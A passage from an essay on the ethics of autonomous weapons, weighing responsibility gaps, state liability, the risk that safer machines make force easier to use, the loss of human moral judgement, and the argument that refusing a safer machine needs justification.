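A fair comparison also has to count the soldiers' wrongful attacks for which nobody is to blame. In Danaher's example, soldiers make 200 wrongful attacks and the machine makes 50. Suppose somebody is to blame for a quarter of the soldiers' attacks and nobody is to blame for any of the machine's. The machine then has a higher proportion of attacks with nobody to blame (100 per cent against 75 per cent), but a lower number (50 against 150). Someone who thinks war is permissible only if a person can answer for every wrongful death could reject this comparison,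 but would have to explain why the soldiers' 150 are tolerable.

Negligence matters more for machines than for soldiers, because many of a machine's mistakes begin with decisions that people make calmly and in advance. If a fleet of drones attacks hospitals because nobody tested it in snow, the people who approved it without winter tests were careless, even though they meant no harm. They may not be guilty of a war crime, but an army can dismiss them, and a government could make it an offence to deploy a weapon without adequate tests. After the first such attack, a commander who keeps flying the same drones in snow can no longer claim that another was unforeseeable.

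The organisation can be liable as well. International law makes a state responsible for violations by its armed forces, so the state can owe compensation even if no one identifies a guilty individual. Compensation helps a victim's family and gives the government a reason to fix the fault. But it's a poor substitute for blame, because taxpayers pay it and the official who skipped the tests may go unpunished.

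The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because any useful military robot will sometimes err, engineers have a reason to build robots that interpret people's blame correctly and react to it. Arkin's adaptor already does something similar when it disables weapons after an operator criticizes it. Such reactions could prevent the next mistake, but a bereaved family would have little reason to see a software adjustment as somebody answering for the death.

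Sparrow has since narrowed the original argument, conceding in *Robots and Respect* that it probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy than some weapons now in development will have. For example, Sparrow points out in the Jacobin interview that people chose to launch the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, chose the petrol station, and chose gas cylinders as the target. Those people can be held responsible for the strike. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, go further and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. They accept the same assumptions from just war theory as Sparrow, so they don't reach this conclusion by adding up lives.

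### When safer attacks lead to more of them

All the comparisons so far assume that the same attacks will take place whoever carries them out. But a government that expects few casualties may use force more often. With invented numbers:

```
Soldiers: 10 operations × 20 civilian deaths = 200 deaths
Machines: 50 operations ×  5 civilian deaths = 250 deaths
```

If machines cut civilian deaths per operation by 75 per cent, total deaths still rise once there are more than four times as many operations. With five times as many, the total rises by 25 per cent. A trial that measured only errors per decision would not detect this increase.

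Critics such as Noel Sharkey have long argued that governments will be more willing to go to war if none of their own soldiers die. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics have understated it. In survey experiments in two Western countries, support for military action also fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths rose, largely regardless of whether the civilians shared the respondents' religion. A weapon that spares civilians as well as soldiers would therefore remove two sources of public reluctance to go to war.

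Heller nevertheless does not think this argument justifies a ban. High-altitude bombers, remotely piloted drones and even sniper rifles also protect the people who use them, so the argument would apply to most weapons of the past century. A ban would also affect a country defending itself against invasion, whose soldiers would die so that other governments had a reason to hesitate before going to war. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman compare this to holding soldiers and civilians hostage to pressure politicians.

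These replies work better against a ban than against the worry that robots make wars too easy to start. O'Connell points out that careful conduct in battle doesn't make it lawful to start fighting, and describes how the United States has used one legal justification after another for drone strikes outside war zones. Those drones had human pilots, so removing the risk to the attacker may matter more than removing the person from the decision. A country worried about easy wars could require its parliament to approve robotic attacks just as it approves sending troops.

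Total deaths are not the only measure either. The 40 extra operations might be justified if they stopped massacres that would have killed thousands, but probably not if they were assassinations that no government would have risked a pilot for. Nobody has good evidence of how much autonomous weapons would increase the use of force, so the factor of five in the calculation is only an illustration.

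### What people might stop being able to do

People who hand over hard decisions may get worse at making them. According to *Crimes of Dispassion*, organising killing as a technical process encourages the people involved to value their targets less and weakens their own moral agency, and this threatens important restraints on force. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, adds that the erosion of ethical thinking in war may be an early sign of the same erosion in wider public life.

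The mechanism is plausible. An officer who has approved a thousand correct recommendations has had little practice at noticing a wrong one. If that officer is later promoted to write the machines' orders, the lack of practice will affect every machine that follows them. But there is little direct evidence of this effect. Experiments on automation bias measured whether people relied too much on a machine while it was helping them, not whether their judgement was worse after years of using one.

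Combat isn't a very good way to learn moral judgement. Heller argues that most soldiers in a firefight are trying to survive and have no time to reflect on taking a life. An army could give its officers more practice by having them decide what to do in recorded cases and then defend their decisions, much as airline pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator. Writing mission orders takes moral judgement too, and that work grows as machines do more of the fighting.

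Schwarz makes a related argument in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026). The word "responsibility" comes from a Latin verb meaning to pledge, and Schwarz takes it to describe a relation in which one person answers to another, whom they regard as a human and not as a data point. On this view, military talk of "responsible AI" has reduced responsibility to a list of legal requirements that a system must meet, although lawful actions are not always ethical. Schwarz wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.

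This is a fair criticism of an army that treats a legal review as the end of its moral thinking. It is less helpful to someone choosing between the soldier who errs 20 per cent of the time and the machine that errs 5 per cent of the time. A commander can regard the people in a town as human and be ready to answer to them, and still send the machine because it will kill fewer of them. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute, describes AI as the latest step in a long effort to kill from further away, one that speeds up the trend without changing the moral structure that governs it.

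### The case against refusing

If a safer machine is available, the decision not to use it also needs a justification:

1. An attack is justified and will go ahead.
2. The machine would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers would.
3. An attacker should choose the feasible means that wrongly kills fewest people.
4. So the attacker should use the machine, unless some other objection is strong enough to outweigh the extra deaths.

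*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also argues that any argument against these weapons must outweigh the strong moral reasons for them. Heyns accepted, despite the objection about dignity, that there could be an obligation to use robots if they complied with the law better than people. Heller thinks the law already imposes this obligation, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Strawser's earlier work adds another reason to use such weapons, that it is wrong to order soldiers to take deadly risks that serve no purpose.

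Sparrow disputes the third premise. Nobody could excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other forces kill three. People can choose not to target civilians or use excessive force, so we can demand perfect compliance from them, even if they seldom achieve it. Sparrow concludes that sending a machine we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

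This argument is right about deliberate killing, which no comparison can excuse. It is less convincing about honest mistakes, because no soldier can always avoid them. An army that sends 1,000 soldiers knows that some of them will shoot the wrong person, and that some of its machines would too. It can demand perfection from each soldier, but it still has to choose between sending soldiers and sending machines, and the families of the extra 150 victims could reasonably ask why it chose the soldiers.

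Even so, the duty has limits. It applies only if somebody has measured the machine's advantage in conditions like those of the attack, and nobody has published such measurements for weapons. It also favours the safest arrangement available, which might be a person advised by a machine. Finally, it depends heavily on the first premise. If the government decided to attack because it had the machine, the right comparison is with no attack at all.

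Rescue raises fewer of these difficulties. An autonomous boat that saves more swimmers doesn't make a government more willing to start wars, and few people would think it an indignity to be rescued by one. Somebody must still be accountable for the swimmers it misses, and lifeguards must keep up their skills in case it breaks down. But if trials showed that such boats saved more people than human crews could, a coastguard would need a very good reason not to use them.
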